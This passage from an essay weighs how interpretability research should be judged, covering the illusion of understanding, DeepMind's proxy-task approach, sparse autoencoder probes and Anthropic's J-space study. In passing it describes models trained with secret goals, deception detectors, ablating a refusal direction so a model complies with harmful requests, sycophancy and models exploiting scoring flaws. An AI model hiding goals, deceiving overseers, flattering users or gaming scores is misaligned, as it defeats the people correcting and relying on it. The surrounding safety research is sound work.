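The calculation also leaves out harm. A developer can refit a black box only after collecting data from the new conditions, and the model may do damage in the meantime. If one failure would do 50 units of harm, a one in four chance of preventing it is worth 12.5 units, more than the whole project costs. People who worry about dangerous AI often reason this way. But this reasoning can justify almost any project if the assumed disaster is large enough, and anyone using it also has to compare the research with cheaper ways of preventing the same failure.

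A black-box model can be an investment as well. Developers fit scaling laws once and use them to plan many training runs.

### Research that found a use later

Some defenders point out that nobody could have predicted the uses of much earlier research, and do not try to estimate a return. Their favourite example is number theory, the study of whole numbers. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for it and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built a method of encryption that banks, armies and websites came to rely on. It was based on a theorem about remainders that Leonhard Euler had published in 1763.

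A toy example shows what the theorem contributes. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver, who has kept a second exponent, 7, secret, divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets the original message, 4, as the remainder. Euler's theorem guarantees that this works because the product of the exponents, 3 × 7, is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the secret exponent, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each.

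Satellite navigation is another common example. According to Einstein's special and general theories of relativity, both published by 1915, satellite clocks should gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Uncorrected, this would soon ruin the system. Some of the engineers who launched a test satellite in 1977 doubted the prediction, so the team made the correction optional and first measured the clock for about 20 days. The measured rate was within 1% of the predicted one. Relativity gave the engineers the right correction in advance, but they could have taken it from the measurements without the theory. A later use therefore does not prove that the earlier research was necessary.

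These examples also suffer from survivorship bias, because anyone who traces a useful invention back to its origins will always find research that led to something. To learn how often research leads to something useful, one has to start with the research, as Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did for medicine in 2003. They took 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, whose authors had claimed that their findings promised a new treatment or a way to prevent disease. By 2002, 27 of the findings had reached a randomised trial. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those widely.

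Research with a low success rate can still be worth funding, because one very large success can justify funding a hundred failures. Twenty years may also be too short a period to judge by, since Euler's theorem went more than two centuries before it found a practical use. But if a use takes that long to appear, it matters whether the knowledge lasts. A theorem about prime numbers will still apply, whereas a developer may retire a language model within a year or two, and a description of one of its circuits then applies to a network that nobody uses. The possibility of late uses is therefore a better reason to look for findings that hold for many networks, such as how they represent features, than to describe one network in detail.

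### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of how well people know what they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their basic procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
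3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.

When they rated their understanding again along the way, their ratings dropped sharply, and many were shocked by how little they knew (Ylikoski 2009, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*). Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. The first study had only 16 participants, all Yale graduate students, but *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, an MIT thesis, reports a similar drop in a much larger sample of people who tried to explain political policies.

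Some of the drop may come from how the question is worded. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people who hear "How does this work?" may think about how to operate a device instead of how its parts interact. Someone who rates their understanding of a zip highly may mean only that they can close one. The first ratings would then be less foolish, but people would still be mistaking knowledge of how to use a device for knowledge of how it works.

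Keil suggested several causes, and some of them apply to interpretability. One is that understanding something at a high level can make people think they also understand the levels below. Someone who learns that the brakes stop a car may feel they know how brakes work, and a reader who sees the label "Texas features" may feel they know how the network retrieves the capital of Texas. Another cause is that people rarely know what a finished explanation would look like, so they cannot easily check how far they are from one. Someone unsure how a zip works can ask an expert, but Ylikoski points out that scientists often have no such expert, and that journals give detailed rules for reporting data but none for presenting explanations.

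Trout attributes the feeling of understanding to two general biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Three to six months after the trip, 84% misremembered their estimates in the direction of what they thought had happened. Researchers who explain a result they have already seen face the same risk of hindsight bias. As for overconfidence, in a study of common causes of death, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right were wrong 27% of the time, rather than the roughly 1% those odds imply. Trout thinks the feeling of understanding does most damage when it leads people to stop looking for other explanations. He quotes Ptolemy's remark that it was "idle to seek for causes" of objects falling towards the centre, since the Earth was so clearly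 in the middle of the universe.

Ylikoski accepts that the feeling is unreliable but objects that Trout cites no studies of explanation. He also notes that critics have questioned the evidence for a general overconfidence bias. Rozenblit and Keil avoid both problems because they measured people's understanding of explanations and compared it with other kinds of knowledge.

Successful prediction can produce the same feeling. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe a question about dice that Newton answered in the 1690s. Samuel Pepys wanted to know which is most likely: at least one six with 6 dice, at least two with 12, or at least three with 18. The chance of no sixes in 6 throws is (5/6)⁶, so the chance of at least one is

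1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 66.5%.

The other two probabilities are about 61.9% and 59.7%. Newton calculated correctly and chose the first option, but his verbal explanation of why it had to be the most likely was wrong. The same reasoning would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who judged the explanation by the correct answer beside it would have been misled.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett similarly warned in a 2024 *Nature* article that scientists who rely on AI tools may overestimate their own understanding. These scientists may also think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. Messeri and Crockett feared that scientists would produce more research but understand less. They based their argument on earlier research rather than an experiment of their own.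 Their warning applies directly to interpretability when researchers use one language model to label another's features, because a plausible label can make readers feel they understand a feature that nobody has examined.

### Understanding as a testable ability

None of this shows that scientists never understand anything. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists' explanations may be nearly as full of gaps as other people's, but that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what others know. Trout does not reject understanding either. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places him and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum, and de Regt accused him of treating understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout replied that de Regt had misread him. He was criticizing the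 feeling of understanding, and he thinks an explanation belongs in science when it leads to more accurate theories.

Ylikoski distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding by treating it as an ability. A person who understands a system can control it, predict what it will do, or correctly say what would have happened if something had been different. The more varied the cases they can handle, the deeper their understanding. Scientists must also be able to state the principles they are using. Rozenblit and Keil's participants failed a test of this sort, which showed that their confidence was misplaced.

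Researchers can set themselves such tests. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies to Shiffrin and colleagues that every explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who try to prove their own explanations wrong will notice the gaps. He recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions before they see the data, and formal models, which force them to state their assumptions exactly. The predictions they test have to come from the explanation itself, because a correct calculation can hide a wrong explanation, as it did with Newton's dice. Similarly, a probe may predict a network's errors well while the researchers' account of why it works adds nothing.

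This makes prediction the test again, but now it tests whether someone understands the system. Ylikoski denies that understanding is the same as the ability to predict, since people can forecast well without being able to say why, as the Babylonian astronomers did. But he and de Regt both expect someone who understands a system to predict new cases correctly, and Douglas asks the same of any explanation. These predictions don't have to be useful, or better than a black-box forecast of the network's next thousand answers. Lindsey and colleagues passed this kind of test with their California swap, without improving any such forecast.

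Someone who defends interpretability as a long-term investment can reasonably ask funders to wait for benefits, but has no good reason to delay testing the explanations it produces. Newton could check his law of gravity against the Moon's motion decades before it improved the planetary tables. Testing an explanation of a neural network often takes only another run with a few activations changed. If a team's explanations keep failing such tests, its funders have an early reason to stop paying.

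## Should interpretability research be judged by results on tasks?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and checks its progress on tasks with measurable results. It also wants people to judge the more ambitious work by such tasks. Researchers who still aim for full understanding agree that explanations need testing, but they disagree about which tests count and how soon the work should produce useful results.

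### The pragmatic position

The team's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers easily fool themselves, because an explanation can be satisfying without being true or important.
2. So they need experiments that can show them they are wrong.
3. Approximation error, a common measure of progress in reverse-engineering, does not do this well.
4. Success on a well-chosen task does.
5. So people should judge all interpretability research, including attempts at full reverse-engineering, by its payoffs on tasks.

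Approximation error is the part of a network's activity or performance that an explanation fails to reproduce. Eliminating this error would be a great success, but the team thinks that is unrealistic. If a new method cuts the error from 30% to 20%, nobody knows what researchers can now do that they couldn't before.

The team calls its tasks proxy tasks because its real concern is future models, which nobody can study yet. For example, it wants to be able to find hidden goals in powerful AI systems. As a proxy, some researchers can train a current model to have a secret goal and ask others to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise like this. Google DeepMind considers it valuable but imperfect, because the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents. Some of the successful methods amounted to a clever search for those documents.

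A proxy task can also be a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The team asks for predictions about more than interpretability's own concepts. It considers "this feature has causal effects and seems to represent being tested" weaker evidence than "adding this vector makes the model blackmail people more often".

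This makes the proposal less strict than it first sounds. A team that proposes a new method has to compare it with simpler ones, but if the team offers an insight that matters for safety, it mainly has to derive a surprising prediction and test it. Douglas and Ylikoski ask much the same of any explanation, whether or not it matters for safety.

The team warns that researchers can optimise a proxy too hard. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test set full of them and miss a model that deceives people more carefully. Researchers therefore have to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal, and replace the task if that happens.

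The team changed course when it did for two further reasons. It thinks models now do things worth investigating in their own right, such as recognising when they are being tested, which gives researchers better tasks to work on. It also thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, partly because networks often compensate when researchers disable a part. It suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that nearly all the successes so far concern the clear structure. But it does not rule out that ambitious work will succeed, and it wants some of the field to continue it.

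### Sparse autoencoders as the test case

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features. It hoped they would provide a readable version of any activation, which would make many other problems in interpretability easier. It measured progress by how few features were active at once and how well the network worked when run on the rewritten activations. New designs improved both measures, but the team says it learned little in the first six months about whether its original hope was justified.

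Classification gave a clearer test. An ordinary linear probe multiplies each of a layer's activations by a learned number and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

A sparse autoencoder probe does the same with a small number of features:

score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ + c.

Researchers had good reason to expect the second kind of probe to do better on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data is short. The ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, so it may learn to detect short prompts instead of harmful ones. A probe that can use only a few features with clear meanings, such as "weapons" or "asks for secrecy", has fewer chances to make this mistake, and a person can check which features it relies on.

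In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training examples. Probes that used sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets. They chose difficult conditions, such as few or mislabelled examples, where a handful of meaningful features should help most. Averaged over the datasets, sparse autoencoder probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in every condition. They did better on some individual datasets, so the researchers also tested adding them to a combination of other methods, but this gave no consistent improvement.

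Sparse autoencoders also seemed to help find misleading correlations and badly labelled data, until the team got similar results with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this happened repeatedly, although the researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and the one at Google DeepMind, so the two results are not fully independent.

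One possible reason for the failures is that the rewriting discards useful information that an ordinary probe can still use. Google DeepMind notes that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the error is more than noise. Another possibility is that the features are often the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen themselves, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

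Both probing studies tested sparse autoencoders on concepts that researchers had already named and collected examples of. The method has done better at finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers used it to discover that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and they used a closely related tool to find that models plan ahead. Sparse autoencoders also helped investigators find the secret goal in the exercise. One study found that they seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

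The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for exploring, but someone who knows what to look for should collect labelled examples and train a probe. It cut its investment in them because the benefits did not seem to justify the effort the field was putting in.

The case supports the team's complaint about approximation error, since better reconstruction had not led to better probes. It also shows the risk of relying on one kind of task, because someone who judged sparse autoencoders only as classifiers would have missed what they are best at.

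### The argument from a poor record

The May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers generalises from cases like this one. Besides arguing that models are too complex for short explanations, it claims that more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. It recommends cutting resources for the research, but not ending it.

Several of its examples are methods that looked convincing until somebody tested them. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2020 researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values and found that the maps hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what those layers had learned. In 2021 another team looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern, but the same neuron showed a different pattern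 on another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When it changed the format of the task slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

These failures, like the heart drugs that Howick cited, do not show how often such research fails. Saliency maps also show which parts of an input matter, but do not describe a mechanism.

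Potts offers counterexamples. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a design that beat the best existing ones. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. State space models, a rival to the transformer, had no equivalent, and the discovery helped engineers design better state space models. Potts also counts improvements that came from informal study of how networks learn, but someone who doubts the value of tracing circuits could accept those improvements without changing their mind.

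Nearly all of Potts's examples made models more capable, and he concedes that interpretability has done much less for safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this in its behaviour, looked for the causes without special tools, and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the model's circuits to do this. Potts writes that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, but would also invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working.

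He wrote this in August 2025, shortly before work on internals played a real part in a safety audit, when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Judging research by the actions it supports

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the success of interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that it produces insights about a model that guide decisions outside interpretability. The paper rates research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests that action. "This could help safety research" rates low on both, while a method for correcting a false fact in a model's weights, with experiments showing that it works, rates high.

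They object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Someone who steers a model with a sparse autoencoder should also try prompting the model or fine-tuning it. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, these ordinary methods often did better. A useful intervention should also work on other models and leave unrelated abilities intact.

The problem is common even among researchers who accept the aim. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who said they were not actionable enough.

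Orgad and colleagues count any benefit to the people who build, use or regulate models, whereas Google DeepMind cares mainly about the safety of advanced AI. Orgad and colleagues do not expect every paper to be useful immediately, and they accept the computer scientist David Bau's point that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Their standard works best for judging what finished research has contributed and is harder to apply to a project that has just begun.

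### The case for full understanding

Defenders of ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain networks completely, also give practical reasons for it. One is that understanding a model's mechanisms can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same behaviour. A model that behaves well in every test may be trustworthy, or it may behave well only until it has a chance to misbehave. Defenders compare testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. With a debugger, a programmer can see the program's whole state and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

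Another reason is that future AI systems may be very different from current ones. Like the Phillips curve, a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning when conditions change, so these researchers want to know why it works.

They also point to progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like the one about Anna, Ben and the ticket. Their circuit had over 1,500 channels across more than two dozen attention heads, and it left out the network's other layers. By late 2025 researchers at OpenAI had found circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for roughly comparable behaviours. The OpenAI researchers also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activity on general text instead of on text from the same task.

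However, the newer circuits come from models that the researchers trained to have few connections. This shows that people can build networks with simple circuits, but not that the networks already in use contain them. The researchers hope to extend the method to existing models.

Defenders of ambitious work say it does get feedback, because they can measure how much of a behaviour survives when they remove everything that should be irrelevant if an explanation is right. Every existing explanation scores zero on the strictest measures they can devise, so they start with weaker ones and try to work up. They take the zeros as a sign that the measures leave plenty of room for progress, though a sceptic could just as well take them as a sign of how little the field has explained.

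One objection is that nobody could understand a large network completely, because it contains too much detail about the world. Even someone who looked up only the details relevant to one question would have to show that nothing else in the network changes the answer. Defenders can make the weaker claim that understanding makes answers more reliable but not certain, but critics can then ask how this differs from pragmatic interpretability.

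The objection is strong against promises of certainty, but it doesn't defeat the argument about separating hypotheses, because that may require knowledge of only one part of the network. Claiming greater reliability instead of certainty does bring the two sides closer, because they can test on a task whether an explanation makes people's answers more reliable.

### Can researchers choose the right task in advance?

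One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement argued that planning for impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some researchers should do it. It thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it, though it admits this is hard to measure. It advises people who follow their curiosity to set a limit of about two weeks, which they can extend once, and then look for a task that confirms what they have found.

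The team's favourite example fits this advice only partly. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic began the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, with no task in mind. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the search. In another project, his collaborators spent a month or two asking what a model's "assistant" character is before they found anything they could measure. Google DeepMind answers that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover. That is plausible, but it means the right time limit depends on the researchers and the models they can study.

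A complaint from 2026 is that once everyone uses task scores, the projects that survive will be those that win on the task, whether or not they teach anybody how a model works. Research on internals is slow and expensive, and it has to compete with methods that ignore internals. For example, the natural language autoencoder uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Its developers warn that it may describe things the activations do not contain. It could score well as a monitoring tool without giving a reliable account of the model.

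Google DeepMind's rule partly answers this, because research aimed at understanding can pass by making a correct prediction. But scores are easier to compare than predictions, so a busy manager or reviewer may still prefer scores. For now, though, academic publishing seems to discourage researchers from focusing on task results. Orgad and colleagues write that interpretability papers can get published for a new method alone, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering.

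### Both standards applied to one result

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The team looked for something with a similar function in Claude, without claiming that Claude has experiences.

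Its method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the activations h at a middle layer. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in h would alter the activations at the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand varied prompts to get a table of numbers, J. The network's last step normally turns its final activations into a score for every word, using another table, W. The lens skips the layers in between:

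word scores = W × norm(J × h),

where "norm" is the network's usual rescaling. The words with the highest scores are the ones that these activations tend to make the model say at some point. In one test, the researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 silently. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", while the model wrote only the sentence.

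The team uses the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to change the answer by swapping the concept's internal representation with that of another, and counted how often the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

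| What the researchers swapped | New concept in the top five |
|---|---|
| The word directions from the lens | 88% |
| The part of each concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part of each concept outside the J-space | 5% |

Only about 6–7% of a typical concept's representation lay inside the J-space. The researchers scaled every change to the same size, so the difference came from the direction of the change. When they held the J-space fixed, changing the part outside it had no effect.

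*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space. Claude then said that a Spanish passage was in French, but continued it in Spanish.

The result easily passes the test of making falsifiable predictions. The most impressive prediction is that if the model reasons silently with things it might say, teaching it what to say should change how it acts. The team trained Claude to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. Nanda, who contributed to the commentary, admires this experiment but thinks other theories of how models work could also have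 suggested it.

Nanda and two junior colleagues repeated some of the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is weaker or the researchers made mistakes. For questions that need two facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. That is weak evidence for a separate step, though Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it.

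The lens has a more modest record as a practical tool. Nanda predicts in his commentary that it will be good at suggesting explanations for odd behaviour but worse at confirming them, with many false alarms. In one case it showed that Claude suspected some search results of containing a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text. Nanda had not thought of this explanation when he read the example. In Anthropic's work with an automated auditor, the lens helped moderately more than sparse autoencoders did. It matched natural language autoencoders in some settings but did much worse in others, such as detecting models that exploit flaws in how people score them. By the standard of Orgad and colleagues, the most important comparison is with an auditor limited to questioning the model and reading its answers.

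The work explains little of the network by the ambitious standard. It identifies some of the quantities a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them, and it can identify only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic reports that Claude loses its more complex reasoning when researchers block the J-space but still converses normally, so most of what Claude does must happen outside the J-space.

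The experiment also gives a new reason to distrust approximation error. If an explanation reproduced 93% of a concept's representation and left out only the part in the J-space, its error would be 7%, but it would miss nearly everything that lets the model report the concept. Ambitious researchers can avoid this mistake by testing their circuits with interventions, which would reveal what was missing.

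### What would count as failure?

Google DeepMind says researchers should stop a project if they have explored for two weeks, extended the limit once and still can't find a task that confirms their insight. The team wants its work as a whole to prove useful within about ten years, by around 2035, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AI as capable as people will arrive in two to five years. It does not say what would show that the change of direction was a mistake. One sign would be that the methods that win on today's proxy tasks keep losing on later models, which researchers could check each time a new model comes out.

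AI Frontiers argues that the field has already had enough time and that its record should decide how much support it gets, but doesn't name a result that would restore confidence in it. Potts does name one. He would have been convinced if interpretability had played a meaningful part in fixing GPT-4o's sycophancy. He sets no deadline, and neither do Orgad and colleagues, whose criteria apply to individual pieces of research.

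In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, one of the optimists, wrote that interpretability might achieve something like an MRI scan for AI in five to ten years. A doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan without learning how the brain thinks, so a tool that reliably found serious faults in models might fit this description even if researchers didn't fully understand the models.

Defenders of full understanding are the hardest to hold to account. They accept that it may be impossible, and some ask for ten years of work before anyone judges it. Their nearest milestone is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, but they have set no date. They could set one and say in advance which intervention tests the explanation has to pass. Missing the date would give funders a reason to move money elsewhere, though it would not prove full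 understanding impossible.
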